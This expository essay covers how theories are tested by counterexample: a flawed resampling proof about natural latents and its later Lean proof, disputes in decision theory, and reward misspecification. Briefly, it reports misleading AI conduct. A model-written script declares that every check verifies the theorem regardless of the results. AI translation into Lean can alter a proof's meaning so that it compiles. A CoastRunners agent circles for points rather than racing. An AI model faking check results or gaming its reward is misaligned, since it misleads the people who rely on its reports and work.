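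The proof obtains such a latent in two stages. The first, called resampling, replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′ drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given Y. Since Λ′ depends only on Y, one redundancy condition now holds exactly. The second stage improves the latent until no error can fall without another rising, and merges values that have become interchangeable, such as all the temperatures at which the mirror fogs.

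The argument depended on Λ′ being nearly as good as Λ. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell had argued that if both of Λ's redundancy errors are at most ε, the remaining redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. Their computer search for the worst case reached only about 8ε, and they thought a better proof might lower the bound to 4ε. They expected the result to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents.

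### A ratio above ten

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty to practice this kind of proof. It had closed, so they set out to improve the bound instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes how they spent about 20 hours working through the proof before finding a fatal flaw, and several more days verifying it.

The researchers wanted numerical support for a tighter bound before trying to prove one, but their program produced a case in which the error grew by a factor of more than 10. They had already checked the theorem's proof carefully and were confident of every step. One of them was convinced that the program was wrong and spent a full day looking for a bug. They then recomputed the case with sympy, a Python library that can calculate to any number of digits the user chooses, and the error still grew by a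 factor of more than 10.

When told of this in October 2025, the theorem's authors replied that they had found similar cases "but thought it was just numerical error".

A simpler case of the same kind can be worked by hand. Let X and Y be bits, each about equally likely to be 0 or 1. They are equal except that, with a small probability p, X is 0 and Y is 1. Let Λ be 0 whenever X is 0, and a fair coin toss whenever X is 1.

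Once X is known, Y gives no further information about Λ, so one redundancy error is zero. Someone who knows only that Y is 1 will treat Λ as a fair coin toss, which is wrong only in the rare case when X is 0. In that case, learning X provides one bit of information about Λ, so the other redundancy error is about p bits.

Now resample from Y. The new latent is a coin toss whenever Y is 1, including the rare case. Someone who sees that X is 0 is almost certain that Λ′ is 0 as well. In the rare case, this person is wrong half the time, and the event they had thought nearly impossible carries about log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The new error is a little under ½ p log₂(1/p). If p is one in a thousand, that is 4.7 times the old error. At one in a million it is 9.7 times, which already breaks the bound, and at one in a billion it is 14.7 times. There is no ceiling. (The theorem assumed that no combination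 of values is impossible, but giving the missing combinations a far smaller probability than p hardly changes these figures.)

A search that stops at probabilities of one in a thousand would seem to confirm the theorem, and searching much smaller probabilities requires more precise arithmetic. At p = 10⁻¹⁸ the true ratio is about 30, but ordinary floating-point numbers hold about sixteen digits, so a program that adds 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.5 gets 0.5 and loses the rare case. Lorell and Wentworth pushed Harwood and Gillen's example to probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, then took a limit to show that the ratio grows without bound. Even high-precision software needs checking. SymPy occasionally dropped digits without warning, and Harwood and Gillen switched to Mathematica.

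### The step that failed

A counterexample to a theorem shows that the proof contains a mistake, but not where the mistake is. The resampling proof measured errors by KL divergence, which is the average of log(P/Q) over P, where P is the true probability of an outcome and Q is the probability that an approximate model gives it.

The proof first replaces the latent with one that equals Λ with some small probability and is blank otherwise. This shrinks every error by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. The proof then replaces each tiny KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two distributions when the square roots of their probabilities are used as coordinates. Three steps, each of length at most √ε in suitable units, lead from one of the two relevant distributions to the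 other, so the distance between them is at most 3√ε. Squaring this gives the bound of 9ε.

A reader had already said that the scaling step felt like magic and that they were "kinda suspicious of it". The step is valid, and so is the approximation when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome. The mistake was to use them together, because scaling shrinks P and Q by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

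Suppose P gives some rare event a probability of 4z and Q gives it z. For small z, the KL divergence (using natural logarithms) is about 2.55z, while the approximation gives 2z. If P gives the event 100z instead, the divergence is about 362z and the approximation gives 162z. In both cases, the ratio between the two stays about the same as z shrinks. The authors first replied to Harwood and Gillen that the flaw might not be fatal, because the term they had neglected does go to zero. It does, but the term they had kept goes to zero just as fast. After experimenting with the code, they agreed that the proof had failed and put the chance of a "fundamental and fatal flaw" in a large part of their theory at over 80 per cent.

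The counterexample doesn't affect the argument about Alice and Bob, which uses deterministic latents from the start and doesn't need resampling. The authors did lose their reason for thinking that deterministic latents cover all the cases that stochastic ones do. But the counterexample only removed a step from the proof of the bounty conjecture, so it was what Lakatos called a local counterexample.

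### Changing how error is measured

The point where the proof broke suggested replacing KL divergence, which can become very large when one probability is tiny compared with the other. At the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a version of the theorem using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and takes the mean of the two results. The average is at least half of either distribution, so the ratio of either distribution to the average cannot exceed two. In the hand-worked case above, the error measured this way grows by a factor of about 1.8, however small p is.

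The square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence is also a true distance, so Lorell could add up steps without approximation. If a and b are the square roots of the two original redundancy errors, the square root of the new one is at most 2a + b. Since (2a + b)² is at most 5(a² + b²), the new error is at most five times the sum of the original two. The same argument works for mediation, which the August theorem did not cover.

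The new theorem is true, but it replaces KL divergence with a different measure. KL divergence measures how much worse we describe or predict the world when we use the wrong distribution, so there is reason to think minds would favour models that keep it low. Lorell called the replacement somewhat ad hoc by comparison and wanted a better justification for whichever measure they ended up with.

The two authors also tried to salvage a result using KL divergence. They conjectured that when several conditions are imposed on a distribution one after another, the errors add up in a controlled way. Lorell refuted the most general form numerically. After an evening's work with a language model, they proved that for the two redundancy conditions, the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors. The case above doesn't break this result because the error is averaged over the original distribution,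 in which the surprising event never happens, whereas the broken theorem averaged over the resampled one.

One reader had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, write a program to look for counterexamples to the Jensen–Shannon theorem. The program found none, and the reader admitted not having read the code. The first script checks four examples, then prints that all of them verify the theorem, regardless of the results.

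### Failed searches as evidence

Harwood and Gillen meanwhile returned to the original conjecture, with KL divergence, and looked for cases where every deterministic latent is much worse than the best stochastic one. Two simple latents limit how large the best deterministic latent's error can be, as Harwood explains in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*. A constant latent satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X;Y). A latent that copies X satisfies mediation perfectly and has a redundancy error of H(X|Y). The constant's error is small when X and Y are nearly independent, and the copy's error is small when they are nearly identical.

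For two fair bits, Harwood and Gillen found the worst ratio, about 1.82, where X and Y agree 89 per cent of the time. The constant latent and the copy latent then each have an error of half a bit, while the best stochastic latent they found has an error of about 0.275 bits. They nearly proved that this is the worst case for fair bits, but showed only that small changes can't improve their stochastic latent. When they gave X and Y three values each, long automated searches found ratios of about 1.79. A few runs gave higher ratios, but only because the optimiser had failed to find the best latent.

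They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture. It was better than the evidence their search had given for the bound of nine, because they had learned to distrust their software, traced the unusually high ratios, and could compare the results with formulas. Still, the searches covered only very small variables, and the optimiser got stuck more often as the variables grew. In January 2026 they had no good leads on a general proof and suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

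### The machine-checked proof

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It shows that for any X and Y with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the total for any stochastic latent. Lorell had spent about a month trying ways for language models to write the proof.

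The conjecture is true, but a constant of 1,771 makes it of little use. If a stochastic latent has a total error of a thousandth of a bit, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below 1.771 bits. For a pair of bits, the constant latent always does better than that, because its error can't exceed one bit.

Other people then lowered the constant, largely with AI models. Claude Fable brought it down to 698, and later work reached 96. Lorell's experiments had suggested that the true value was about 1.84, close to what Harwood and Gillen had found. A reader suspected that it was higher and proved in Lean that it is at least 1.948, so the earlier searches had missed slightly worse cases. The best constant lies between 1.948 and 96, and contributors hope that a proof near the true value will explain why the theorem holds. The current proof does not explain this, and Lorell called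 it unfit for human readers and declined to put it into prose.

### A stronger version that fails

One reader disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, because a deterministic latent can then make up for poor mediation with good redundancy. The reader wanted a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most some constant times larger. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5.

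Let X be a fair bit and let Y be X flipped with probability 0.1, so X and Y share 0.531 bits of information. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability 0.1 and is otherwise blank. Conditioning on the latent removes the shared information only when it reveals X, so the mediation error is 0.9 × 0.531, or about 0.478 bits. Given Y, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X remain, and the latent resolves this uncertainty a tenth of the time, so one redundancy error is 0.0469 bits. The other redundancy error is zero because Y adds no information about the latent once X is known.

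A deterministic latent must now have a mediation error of at most 0.478 bits, which rules out the constant latent, whose error is 0.531 bits. To bound the redundancy error of the others, we can arrange the four possible pairs in a ring, in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, so that neighbouring pairs share either their X or their Y. Wherever the latent differs between two neighbours, the bit they share doesn't determine it, and this adds half of 0.469 bits to the redundancy error. A latent that isn't constant must change at least twice around the ring, because it has to return to its starting value. Its redundancy error is therefore at least 0.469 bits, and copying X gives exactly that.

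The ratio is 0.469 to 0.0469, or 10. If the latent reveals X with probability 0.01, the ratio is 100, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks. No constant bounds the ratio, so the stronger version is false. This argument covers every deterministic latent, unlike the seven failed candidates in the bounty discussion.

The theorem that Lorell proved is unaffected. The stochastic latent's errors add up to 0.525 bits, only slightly less than the constant latent's 0.531. Claude Opus 5 also pointed out that the failure is narrow. If the deterministic latent may exceed the mediation limit by 0.01 bits, the constant becomes admissible once the revealing probability falls below about 0.019, and the ratio in this family of cases never goes above about 53. The failure occurs because a stochastic latent can randomize between two deterministic ones and land anywhere in between, which a single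 deterministic latent can't do. The reader who had asked for the stronger result accepted that it was false and began working on a weaker one.

### What the computer checked

The August 2025 proof failed because careful people accepted a wrong step. Lean removes most of that risk, but it checks only the formal statement it is given, which may differ from what the author meant. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to make the translation compile. They argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the written proof it accompanies.

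Something similar happened with natural latents. A contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observations, read the formal definitions and was satisfied with them. He then noticed that the proof covered the wrong kind of redundancy. He had meant that any single observation should be enough to recover the latent, but the formal statement required all the observations except one. With two observations these conditions are the same, so the original theorem would not have revealed the difference. He later proved the version he wanted. In another case, Claude Opus 5 pointed out that the files that lowered the constant to 698 still had 1,771 in the main theorems that other people would import.

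The best check on Lorell's theorem came from someone who had formalized the conjecture by hand before he published. With a little extra code to connect the two versions, Lorell's proof also proved that version. A misstatement would have to appear in both, which different people wrote separately.

The proof checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final verification of every proof. The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. The current version would have rejected it. Lean's developers had a fix ready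 within an hour of the bug report.

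## Testing a decision theory on imagined choices

According to a decision theory, the rational action in every choice it covers is the one that scores highest on the theory's formula. A critic looking for a counterexample invents a choice and specifies what each outcome is worth to the agent, what causes what, and what the agent believes. The critic then works out which action scores highest and argues that a rational person would not take it. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but no program can verify that an action is foolish in the way that Lean can verify that a proof is valid. The argument usually rests on a judgement that the critic hopes readers will share, and some philosophers doubt that such judgements can refute a theory.

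In everyday life, actions are mostly correlated with outcomes because they cause them, and in those cases the leading theories recommend the same choice. To separate the theories, a critic needs an action that is evidence of something it doesn't cause, which is why the invented choices are strange.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent. It gives an action a the score

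U(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

where the sum covers every possible state of the world s, u(a, s) is what the outcome is worth to the agent, and P(s | a) is the probability of s given that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action would bring about. Its formula is

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

where do(a) means that we imagine changing the action and leave alone everything that the action does not affect.

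The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give a version with exact figures in *Functional Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if not.

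Under EDT, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both gives a 1 per cent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 per cent chance of $1,000, which comes to $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

Under CDT, the choice cannot change what is already in the box. If the agent thinks the opaque box is full with probability q, taking it alone has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so decision theorists say it dominates taking only the opaque box.

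Two-boxers know that one-boxers usually leave richer, but their standard answer is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could invent such a predictor, for example one who pays only people who always pick the alphabetically first action. Nobody would adopt that rule as a result. But Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's predictor is different, because she responds to the choice she expects, not the reasoning behind it. Anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

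EDT also has an awkward case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives 99 per cent of them lung cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Suppose that 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion. A smoker then has a 10.8 per cent chance of escaping cancer, and a non-smoker has an 89.2 per cent chance. Under EDT, smoking scores $109,000 and abstaining scores $892,000, so the agent gives up a harmless pleasure because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT, smoking scores $1,000 more than abstaining, however likely she thinks it is that she has the lesion.

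Defenders of EDT answer this case with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the agent can notice how strongly she wants to. Once she has taken that craving into account, smoking provides no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT recommends smoking.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, therefore use a case in which the agent has no craving she could notice. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and will refuse. When the letter arrives, paying is good news because it means there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying.

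The payment has no effect on termites, though. If 1 per cent of houses have them, people lose $10,000 on average to termites whether they pay or refuse when they get such letters. Those who pay lose another $990 on average to the predictor.

### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several intended counterexamples to causal decision theory (CDT). In one of them, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, but not if she is one and would die too. Pressing is worth +10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, and doing nothing is worth 0. She thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that she is a psychopath. But she also thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press such a button, so the probability that she is one, given that she presses it, is 95 per cent.

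Pressing the button doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses the initial 5 per cent probability that she is one. Pressing then scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = +5, which is better than the 0 for not pressing. But once she has decided to press, she has strong evidence that she is a psychopath, and the score becomes 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85. Egan concluded that pressing is irrational and that CDT wrongly recommends it.

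In the smoking lesion, the hidden condition harms the agent whether or not she smokes, but here it determines whether her own action harms her, which is why the evidence matters even under CDT. According to *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, Egan had a systematic way to turn any counterexample to EDT into one against CDT.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, replied that the agent shouldn't act on her first calculation. The more she leans towards pressing, the more she suspects that she is a psychopath, and the worse pressing looks. Leaning away has the opposite effect. If p is the probability that she is a psychopath, pressing scores 10 − 100p, which is zero when p is 10 per cent. Her deliberation settles there, with both options equally attractive. If nobody who refrains is a psychopath, she reaches this point when she thinks she is about 10.5 per cent likely to press.

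Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *CDT for reflective agents* that Egan's description of the agent may not be coherent. If pressing is rational and she knows she is rational, then she knows she will press, so she can't remain 95 per cent confident that she isn't a psychopath. A critic of a decision theory can stipulate the payoffs but can't freely stipulate the agent's beliefs about her own choice, because those depend partly on what the theory recommends. Schwarz concludes that CDT recommends indecision here, not pressing.

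It is less clear what the agent should then do. Joyce allows her to choose either option, so pressing is still permissible. If she lets a weighted coin decide, she presses about one time in ten and loses 85 on average when she does. Her overall expected loss is about 9, while someone who never presses loses nothing. Soares and Levinstein raise this objection with a similar case. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Benjamin Plommer (2015) argues that one rival account, on which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, often calculates expected utilities incorrectly. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

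Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argued in *Smokers and psychos* (2010) that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. In a later paper, *Push the Button*, he tried to show that anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem must also press the button in Egan's case.

His argument adds a second button, B, to Egan's button, A. B also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it lowers the payoff slightly, say by 1 unit, and is no evidence that the presser is a psychopath. If the only choice is between B and doing nothing, the agent should press B, which scores +4. If she has to press one of the two buttons, A is better by 1 unit whether or not she is a psychopath, so a two-boxer has to prefer A. With all three options available, A therefore beats B, and B beats doing nothing. Removing B can't make A worse, so she should press A in Egan's original case.

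In *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, Harold Noonan accepts this reasoning but argues that, since pressing Egan's button is plainly irrational, taking both boxes must be irrational too. The two philosophers agree on how the verdicts are connected but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about which verdict is harder to give up.

Schwarz rejects the reasoning because the agent's beliefs change as she decides. When she must press A or B, CDT recommends A, so she expects to press A and becomes 95 per cent sure that she is a psychopath. A then scores −85 and B scores −86, and doing nothing would be better than either. B was better than doing nothing only while she was confident that she was sane. Noonan holds fixed the probability that she is a psychopath given that she presses B, which does stay low. But CDT uses her overall probability of being a psychopath, which rises as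 she leans towards A.

### Functional decision theory and Death in Damascus

Yudkowsky and Soares, alignment researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted a theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion case. They point out that a follower of CDT would commit herself to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. She would never commit herself to giving up smoking, because that wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters, and they think the difference is that a predictor has to model the agent's reasoning, while a lesion does not.

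Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent's brain computes the function, and other systems may compute it too. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, an accurate predictor's model of the agent gives the same answer as the agent. The formula is

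U(a) = Σ P(s | do(fdt = a)) · u(a, s)

In functional decision theory, we imagine changing the output of the agent's decision function wherever anything computes it. In Newcomb's problem, this changes the prediction as well as the choice, so taking one box scores far higher than taking both. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent's arteries don't compute her decision, so changing it doesn't change whether she has the lesion, and she can smoke.

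Soares and Levinstein concede that Newcomb's problem divides people too evenly to count as evidence for either side. They rely instead on Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978. Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you live if you and Death are in different cities tomorrow. Death predicted yesterday where you would go, and he is never wrong.

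Under CDT you can't settle on either city. If you are 90 per cent sure that you will stay, staying scores 100 and fleeing scores 899. But the more you lean towards fleeing, the more dangerous Aleppo looks. On Joyce's account, deliberation stops when you are 50.05 per cent likely to stay, so you may well spend your last dollar travelling to the city where Death is waiting. Under FDT, you reason that Death will be wherever your decision function sends you, so you stay in Damascus and keep the dollar.

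Ahmed added a coin to the problem. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 you can buy a truly random coin to choose the city for you. Death can predict whether you will buy it but not how it will land, so buying it gives you a 50 per cent chance of living. Without it, you will certainly die. Yet under CDT the coin scores 499, while the scores for staying and fleeing add up to 1,000. At least one of them is therefore always 500 or more, so if you follow CDT you will decline the coin and die.

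Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that some version of CDT might buy the coin. They add a third case to catch every standard version. You can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free or climb Mount Olympus for a fee, and Death will meet you wherever he predicted you would be. Dying on Olympus includes a conversation with the gods. The payoffs are:

| Your choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
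|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Choosing either city dominates climbing Olympus. If Death is waiting in one of the cities, even going to that city scores 0, while climbing scores −1. If Death is on Olympus, going to either city scores 1,000, while climbing scores 500.

CDT therefore rules out Olympus, and its followers die in one of the cities with a payoff of 0. According to FDT, Death will be on Olympus if you go there, so you climb it and get 500. EDT gives the same advice. But as in Newcomb's problem, the dominated option has the better average payoff, and someone already willing to take both boxes there can give the same reply here. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory gets such cases wrong.

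Functional decision theory (FDT) also has trouble with a case that Joyce discussed. You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Hitting him is worth +10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty per cent of people have a lesion that makes them more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Soares and Levinstein object that if shooting and the lesion are almost perfectly correlated, followers of causal decision theory (CDT) shoot a quarter of the time and average −7.5, which is worse than never shooting.

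A lesion can't alter a mathematical function, so to apply FDT they have to decide how a lesion could influence someone who follows it. In the version they choose, the lesion sometimes overrides the function. When it doesn't, the chance of having the lesion is still 20 per cent, so the expected utility of shooting is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, and FDT recommends it. They admit that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors outside the theory's control, which is a defence that two-boxers can also give when they find an empty box in Newcomb's problem.

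### A bomb in plain sight

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following FDT is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take, and put a bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She erred only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

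EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. Under FDT, if your function's output were "left", the simulation's output would have been "left" too, and there would be no bomb. FDT therefore recommends the left box, although you can see the bomb in it. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

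Abram Demski answered that the choice looks different when considered before the prediction is made. Of a trillion trillion people disposed to take the left box, about one will find a bomb there and the rest will pay nothing. Almost everyone disposed to take the right box will pay $100. A disposition to take the left box is therefore the better bet for anyone who values their life at less than 10²⁶ dollars. Demski says that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers fare across all the outcomes of that process.

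Updateless decision theory is a relative of FDT in which the agent picks the policy that looks best by the probabilities she held before she learned anything about her situation. MacAskill offered a counterexample. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that you should still order avocado if your choice is judged by your earlier beliefs. Demski replied that a policy can depend on what you learn. The best policy by your earlier beliefs is to order whichever kind you turn out to like, so the theory recommends hummus.

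Another commenter pointed out that the bomb case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left box, it will take that box. A bomb then means that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and updateless decision theory also recommends paying the $100. The case works as a counterexample only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too. A later version, in *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment Theory* (2026), stipulates that the predictor asked what you would do on seeing a bomb. FDT still recommends the left box in that version.

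Schwarz reaches a similar verdict with a less violent example. You can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in such a position again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and rarely threatens anyone who won't. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are seldom threatened. Schwarz objects that you have already been threatened. A defender of FDT in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* compares a near-certain loss of $1 with a one-in-a-googol chance of losing $1,000,000, and prefers the second. The two sides again calculate from different starting points. Schwarz concedes of this case that "neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

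Schwarz has another case in which it is harder to see any benefit from following FDT. Having children would make you miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not at all. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. People who follow CDT don't have children and live happier lives. One reader objected that the case leads to an infinite regress if every ancestor reasoned identically. Schwarz replied that he had meant the father's choice to be only probably the same as yours.

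MacAskill also questions whether FDT gives definite advice. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT would seem to recommend taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods. In another example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omits it wherever ours does. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what its users take the sign to mean. If that is a matter of interpretation, so is whether a predictor computes your decision function.

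Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that they have no full theory of when two functions are similar enough, or of what would be true if a function gave an output that it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. Schwarz points out that by this rule, if FDT recommended two boxes when it actually recommends one, the opaque box would be both empty and full. Demski says that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because FDT was an umbrella term for several theories. This vagueness makes the theory harder to refute, since a critic has to work out what it advises before showing that the advice is bad.

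### Comparing theories by their winnings

The arguments for one-boxing and for FDT both rely on the fact that some agents end up richer than others. Brian Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that this proves little, because for almost any two theories, someone can construct cases that favor either one. His example is a game in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of one kind of CDT.

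A fair coin lands, and a player called Chooser sees the result. Chooser announces "Up" or "Down", and an opponent called Demon then guesses how the coin landed. Demon wants only to guess correctly, and before the game he accurately predicted what Chooser would announce after each result. Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
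| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Chooser should obviously announce Up. After tails, the better announcement depends on what Demon expected. If he expected Up after either result, hearing Up gives him no information and he guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average. Down would surprise him and he would again guess at random, so Down is worth 22 on average. If he expected Down after tails, Up leads him to guess heads and is worth 40, while Down leads him to guess tails and is worth 44.

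EDT assumes that Demon predicted correctly, so it compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. A Chooser who follows this advice always reveals how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT in effect adds each announcement's payoffs under the two predictions, getting 74 for Up and 66 for Down, and recommends Up. If Chooser follows this advice, Demon learns nothing from the announcement, and she averages 127.

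Followers of EDT win less on average because of the 400, which plays no part in the decision after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, both theories would give the same advice as before, but followers of EDT would win more on average. Weatherson concludes that an evidential theorist can't consistently appeal to average winnings in Newcomb's problem and ignore them here.

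Ian Wells published an earlier case in 2019, in which followers of EDT pay to limit their own options in a later choice. Ahmed called it unfair to compare them with followers of causal decision theory, because the two groups expect to act differently later and so begin with different evidence. Weatherson replies that people also begin with different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect the opaque box to be empty and one-boxers expect it to be full. Weatherson's own game avoids Ahmed's objection, because every Chooser who sees tails has the same beliefs about what she would have done after heads.

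An agent who picked a whole strategy before the coin landed, as updateless decision theory recommends, would take the 400 into account and do at least as well as either rival. Weatherson doesn't claim to have refuted such theories. He thinks other arguments count against them, especially those from cases where a normally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake, as in MacAskill's bomb case.

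### New theories and an open dispute

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis thought that the existing versions of CDT were much the same theory in different notation. Weatherson now counts four families, which make different recommendations to a Chooser who has just seen tails. One recommends Down, as EDT does, Gallow's recommends Up, and a third permits either. Joyce's recommendation depends on how likely Chooser thought each announcement was when she began to deliberate. All four recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that problem alone cannot distinguish them.

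Other philosophers responded to the cases with new theories. *Egan and Agents* keeps EDT but replaces the agent's conditional probabilities with fictitious ones where a test shows that EDT would mislead her. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT and Ahmed's cases support EDT, and proposes an account meant to get all of them right. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes two theories that depart from orthodox CDT only when the agent has foreknowledge of what her choice will lead to. He also describes a response that resembles Lakatos's monster-barring, in which Jack Spencer denies that some kinds of foreknowledge are possible, specifically to protect CDT from apparent counterexamples.

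The argument over FDT also showed that people were evaluating different things. MacAskill suggests using CDT to judge both actions and characters, so that it can be right to defect against a stranger on one occasion and also right to become a person who cooperates. He thinks this captures most of what attracts people to FDT without its verdict on the bomb. Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants, since someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer under CDT too.

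*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defended FDT against the bomb case, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) attacked the theory again. *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as Commitment Theory* describes the debate as an impasse and proposes treating FDT as a theory of which commitments to make in advance, rather than as a rival to CDT and EDT. Followers of FDT could then admit that keeping a commitment is sometimes irrational at the time. The paper's author doubts that the proposal ultimately succeeds and thinks the original defenders of FDT are closer to the truth.

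## Testing an objective by optimising it

Someone testing an objective can use an optimiser, a process that searches for behaviour with a high score, to find counterexamples. A critic of a decision theory has to invent them and then persuade readers that the recommended choice is foolish. The designer of an objective knows what it was for, so there is seldom much argument about whether the result is a failure, provided that the designer can see what the agent actually did.

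### The boat race and Krakovna's list

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers rewarded an agent for points, assuming that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and keep hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

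DeepMind (2020) traces the failure to the reward for hitting targets, which was meant to guide the agent around the course but made circling the best policy. With a potential that measured progress along the course, as in the 1999 method for the tidying robot, the agent would have received no reward for circling.

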